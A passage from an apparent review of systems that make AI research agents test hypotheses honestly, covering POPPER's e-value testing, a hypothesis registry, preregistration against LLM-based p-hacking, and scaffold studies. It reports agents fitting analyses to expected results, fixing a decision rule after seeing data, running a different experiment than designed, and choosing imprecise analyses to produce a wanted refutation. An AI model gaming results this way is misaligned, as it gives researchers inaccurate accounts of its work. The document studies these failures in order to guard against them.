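The risk of deriving the expected answer from the output probably applies to science too, although the detection rates from these studies cannot be applied there. If an agent decides what its hypothesis predicted after seeing the data, its test has the same flaw as the copied median test. Claude Code did something similar when it stated its decision rule only in its conclusion.

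An agent has to respond differently to a failed test in research than in programming, though. In programming, the stated requirements are normally fixed, so the agent changes the code until the tests pass. In research, the prediction comes from a hypothesis that may be false. If an agent treats the prediction as a requirement and keeps revising its analysis until the result matches, it will eventually report support for a false hypothesis.

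## Systems that require agents to try to falsify a hypothesis

The software that runs an agent can make it harder for the agent to keep revising an analysis until the expected result appears. It can withhold the data until the agent has committed to an experiment, keep failed experiments in the count, and block conclusions that the evidence does not support. How much this helps depends on which parts of testing can be turned into rules and which are still left to the model.

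### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER, after the philosopher. Its user supplies a hypothesis in ordinary language, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. No single calculation tests such a claim, so POPPER looks for consequences that existing data can check. Each round has four steps:

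1. A design agent proposes an experiment with a null hypothesis and an alternative. It sees how the data tables are laid out but cannot analyse their contents, so it can't choose an experiment because the result looks good.
2. A separate model call scores the experiment's relevance to the main hypothesis, and the system discards proposals that score too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
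4. The software converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds. If the product reaches a threshold, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five.

Despite the name, the experiments are designed to reject the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect, not the hypothesis under study. This is closer to Fisher's logic than to Popper's. If the rounds run out before the null hypothesis is rejected, the system is instructed to report the hypothesis under study as false.

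### Combining results with e-values

E-values limit false alarms even if an agent keeps running tests and stops at the first success. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. If the gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new experiment, the chance of ever reaching $20 under a true null is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the gambler decides to stop. The threshold for a 5% error rate is therefore 1/0.05 = 20.

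POPPER's conversion formula has an adjustable exponent. One version is

e = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

If the null is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this formula averages exactly 1 over that range. Three experiments might go as follows.

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28 |

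The product passes 20, so the agent can reject the null hypothesis. Failures lower the product, since any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, and a p-value of 1 halves the product. If the agent had begun with a p-value of 1, the product would have been only 14 after the same three successes. The agent can stop at any time, but this freedom requires stronger evidence. A single experiment would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself.

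### Error rates, power and human experts

Huang and colleagues ran POPPER on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and allowed an error rate of 10%, which lowers the threshold to 10. The true hypotheses came from published research in six fields and from laboratory screens of genes that affect two immune proteins. To get false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relationship remained. The table gives the share of false hypotheses that each method accepted, then the share of true ones it accepted (its power).

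| Method | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 64% | 8% / 58% | 9% / 59% |
| Without the relevance check | 13% / 61% | 34% / 90% | 30% / 72% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31% / 74% | 26% / 80% | 17% / 65% |
| One agent with the same data and no protocol | 8% / 38% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |

Among the interleukin-2 hypotheses, POPPER accepts true ones about 7 times as often as false ones, a likelihood ratio that falls to 2.6 without the relevance check. A verdict of "false" is weaker evidence than it seems, since POPPER also gives it to 42% of the true hypotheses, and it only about halves the odds that a hypothesis is true. Huang and colleagues warn that even acceptance can mislead when most candidates are false. If one hypothesis in ten is true, a ratio of 7 leaves more than half of the accepted ones false.

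They also gave 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks, half of them with true hypotheses, to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. POPPER's error rate and power did not differ significantly from the experts', and it worked 9.7 times faster. But the study was too small to show that POPPER and the experts are equally accurate. With nine true hypotheses for each side, even if one side had identified eight as true and the other only four, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.13).

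### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if every experiment's null hypothesis follows from the main one and every p-value is valid. Both depend on the model. In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2 by checking whether the two genes are active in the same tissues (p = 0.031). The design agent reasoned that without regulation there should be no correlation, and the relevance checker scored the experiment 0.8 out of 1. But two genes that are both active in immune cells can correlate across tissues even if neither affects the other, so the experiment's null hypothesis can be false when the main one is true. Collecting more data would then make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

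The laboratory screen found that GRAP2 does regulate interleukin-2, so this run reached the right answer. The benchmark could not have shown the danger of misleading correlations, because shuffling the data removes them along with real ones. On real data, POPPER's error rate could be well above 10%.

An agent can also design a relevant experiment and then run a different one. For the gene RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether nearby genetic variants are linked to immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect RAB39A's activity in a type of white blood cell. It found a very small p-value, and POPPER accepted a false hypothesis. In 128 failed runs, the most common problems were misread p-values (36%) and experiments that could not test the hypothesis effectively (28%). In another 17%, the experiment's null hypothesis did not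 follow from the main null hypothesis. A model assigned these labels, and people checked 30 of them.

The main protection against such mistakes is the relevance check, which is itself a model's judgment. The model rated 84% of a sample of experiments as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. Other models are much less reliable critics. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models judged research proposals before anyone ran them and passed an average of 74% of the unsound ones.

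### A registry of hypotheses

POPPER tests one hypothesis that somebody else has chosen. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi introduced in July 2026, covers a whole investigation in which the agent proposes its own hypotheses. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction and a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and for calculations and analyses it must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further if it gives a reason, but nothing in the record can be deleted.

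The three tasks were to determine which crystal structures are favored in a computer model of atomic forces, and why. They covered dioxides, double perovskites (a family of oxides with two kinds of metal atom at equivalent sites) and simple compounds of metals with nonmetals. GPT-5.5 registered 10 to 20 hypotheses per task and either reached a verdict on each or shelved it. Its confidence in some hypotheses changed substantially. For the perovskites, its confidence in a textbook explanation based on the metal atoms' electrons fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It then refined the explanation, started the new version at 0.58 and refuted that too.

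However, the agent never overturned a hypothesis that it had first rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that either those hypotheses deserved their ratings or the agent did not test them severely enough. The thresholds make the second explanation plausible. To move a hypothesis from 0.7 to "supported", a result need only be 1.7 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. To move it to "refuted", the result must be about nine times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support.

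The agent also chooses the numbers itself, and the software does not check whether a change in belief matches the strength of the evidence. Fixed rules for verdicts can still be useful. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. The system's rate of false support was 6.8% when fixed rules assigned the verdicts and 12.4% when a model assigned them from the same evidence.

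Takahara and Mizoguchi repeated the dioxide task with two weaker models, three times each.

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Longest chain of refinements (average) | Hypotheses left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | None in two runs, all in the third |

In its third run, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any hypothesis. The protocol allowed it to link evidence to hypotheses but could not force it to. Neither weaker model was run without the protocol, so the comparison shows that stronger models use the registry more fully, but it doesn't measure how much the registry helps any of the models.

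### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to take measurements, for instance by classifying thousands of texts, and they can reword the prompt until the classifications produce the effect they want. Ordinary preregistration does little to stop this, because anyone can try an existing model in private before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering the prompt, settings, analysis and a rule for choosing a future model, then running the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

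The researchers tested the idea on two datasets with no effect to find. One consisted of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, so the share written by AI should be zero. The other had 100 pairs of food diaries, and the second day had fewer calories in about half of them. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

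Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers also followed their own protocol, preregistering on 25 March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before that date failed on the first eligible model after it, xAI's Grok 4.20. Someone who preregistered on a random day during the study would have waited about two weeks on average for a new model.

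The published results are detailed enough to provide a baseline for these rates. For the diaries, hacks worked again on the next model 27% of the time, but combinations that had not worked on one model produced the false effect on the next 24% of the time. Choosing a successful hack therefore gave almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve. It also means that the 53% bar is very low. A model that guessed at random would reach it 31% of the time. Only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance, and neither did so again on the next model. For the reviews, the corresponding rates were 26% and 10%, so choosing a successful hack gave more of an advantage.

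Thomas and colleagues did not measure how often a hack would fail if the researcher repeated it on the same model with fresh texts. They made that comparison only for real effects, which the next model detected about as often as the same model did. The protocol protects only against quirks of a particular model. If a chance pattern in the texts causes the false effect, a new model reading the same texts may find it too. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a related template for studies in which agents are the participants, and recommends that researchers disclose their pilot tests.

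### A falsification-first standard

Fa and Culjak, who ran the vitamin D demonstration, want journals to expect that any claim an agent helped derive from existing data will come with the best attempt to refute it, such as a search for confounding or measurement error. Authors would submit an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to break its main claim. Researchers always knew they should make such checks but often lacked the time. Fa and Culjak argue that they lose this excuse when an agent can run the checks with almost no effort.

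They see POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but object that it only reanalyses existing databases. More analysis cannot replace an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, so they would treat an agent's conclusions as hypotheses until someone has run such an experiment.

Fa and Culjak have not tested the standard. In their own demonstration, they told one agent to find no correlation, in effect to refute a claim, and it succeeded by choosing an analysis too imprecise to exclude the other agent's estimate. This suggests that a reviewer's agent could appear to refute a true finding in the same way. Refutation attempts therefore need the same safeguards as the original claim, including checks chosen in advance and enough data to detect the effect.

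### Structure and model ability

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, ran the same models on the same task with and without a scaffold modelled on POPPER. Their agents learn a theory about a simulated world, find that it fails, and must work out a replacement. The scaffold kept a list of rival explanations with their predictions and favoured tests that could refute one of them. Across five models, the number of runs in which the agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 without the scaffold to 5 of 39 with it. But agents made an average of only 0.26 more of the 18 possible findings (95% interval −0.03 to 0.56). Periodic self-criticism raised the average by about as much (0.23) with a twentieth of the extra model calls.

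The agents struggled to find a better theory. In this world, several visible objects can be a single hidden individual that acts through each of them in turn. In the versions that did not reveal this, eleven models with the plain loop gave up their learned theory in 46% of runs, but none thought of the hidden individual. A scaffold can make agents test the explanations they have, but this does not give them an explanation they have not thought of.

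Structure helped far more in *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its agent writes each hypothesis as a rule that an action has a particular result under a particular condition. Before each experiment, the agent fixes what would count as support or refutation. The event that suggested a rule cannot by itself validate it, and the rule can be removed if later counterexamples appear. On a set of household tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 45% for a matched version that could not use learned rules. In a simulated laboratory, the agent had to infer a numerical law relating a property of crystals to a reactor's setting. It tested rival laws and predicted the result for a new crystal before trying it. It completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while three other agents completed none.

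The matched version had no learned rules, so the 31-point difference includes the benefit of having rules as well as the benefit of testing them. The laboratory tasks had no matched version, and Wang and colleagues' software also fitted the laws to the measurements. The results probably differ from Li and colleagues' because the two worlds required different kinds of hypothesis. A law about crystals can be stated using quantities the agent already measures, whereas the hidden individual required a new concept.

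*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research agency ARIA, compared different models in the same system, Albert. One agent proposes hypotheses, another picks one to test and a third runs the experiment. Albert had to discover about five invented laws in each of five simulated worlds. Newer models scored much higher, but results varied by model and by world. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, while neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics.

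The scores show little about how well Albert tested its hypotheses. They count the laws found in the best of three runs and do not penalise false ones, so an agent can add untested guesses to its answer without lowering its score. In a separate task, mixing 40 ingredients to make the best material, Rowstron and Chadha did vary the system, and found that letting it write code or remember strategies from earlier runs brought surprisingly little automatic benefit.

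Scaffolds can matter more on other tasks than in the laboratory-style runs, where they explained little of the variance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered comparison on general assistant tasks, found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The effect of simpler measures can also depend on the model, as it did with the counterexample prompts in the number games. Longer reasoning greatly improved Opus 5.5's performance on the heat tasks without any protocol.

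Several of the systems lack the comparison that would show what their protocol adds.

| System | Same model without the protocol? | What that comparison measured |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | Yes, with one model | True and false hypotheses accepted |
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | GPT-5.5 only, three runs each | Kinds of steps taken, not correct conclusions |
| POPPER-style scaffold (Li and colleagues) | Yes, with five models | Findings backed by evidence |
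| EvoBelief | Yes, but not matched in the laboratory tasks | Tasks completed |
| Preregistering for the next model | Only for real effects | Effects detected again |
| Albert | No | None |

POPPER's results with other models show that its guarantee depends on the model's ability. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, OpenAI's o1 accepted 3% of the false ones and 34% of the true ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accepted 78% of the false ones and 84% of the true ones, so the likelihood ratio of its acceptances was only about 1.07. Both models used the same e-value formula and threshold, but the formula assumes that the p-values a model supplies are valid and cannot correct them if they are not.
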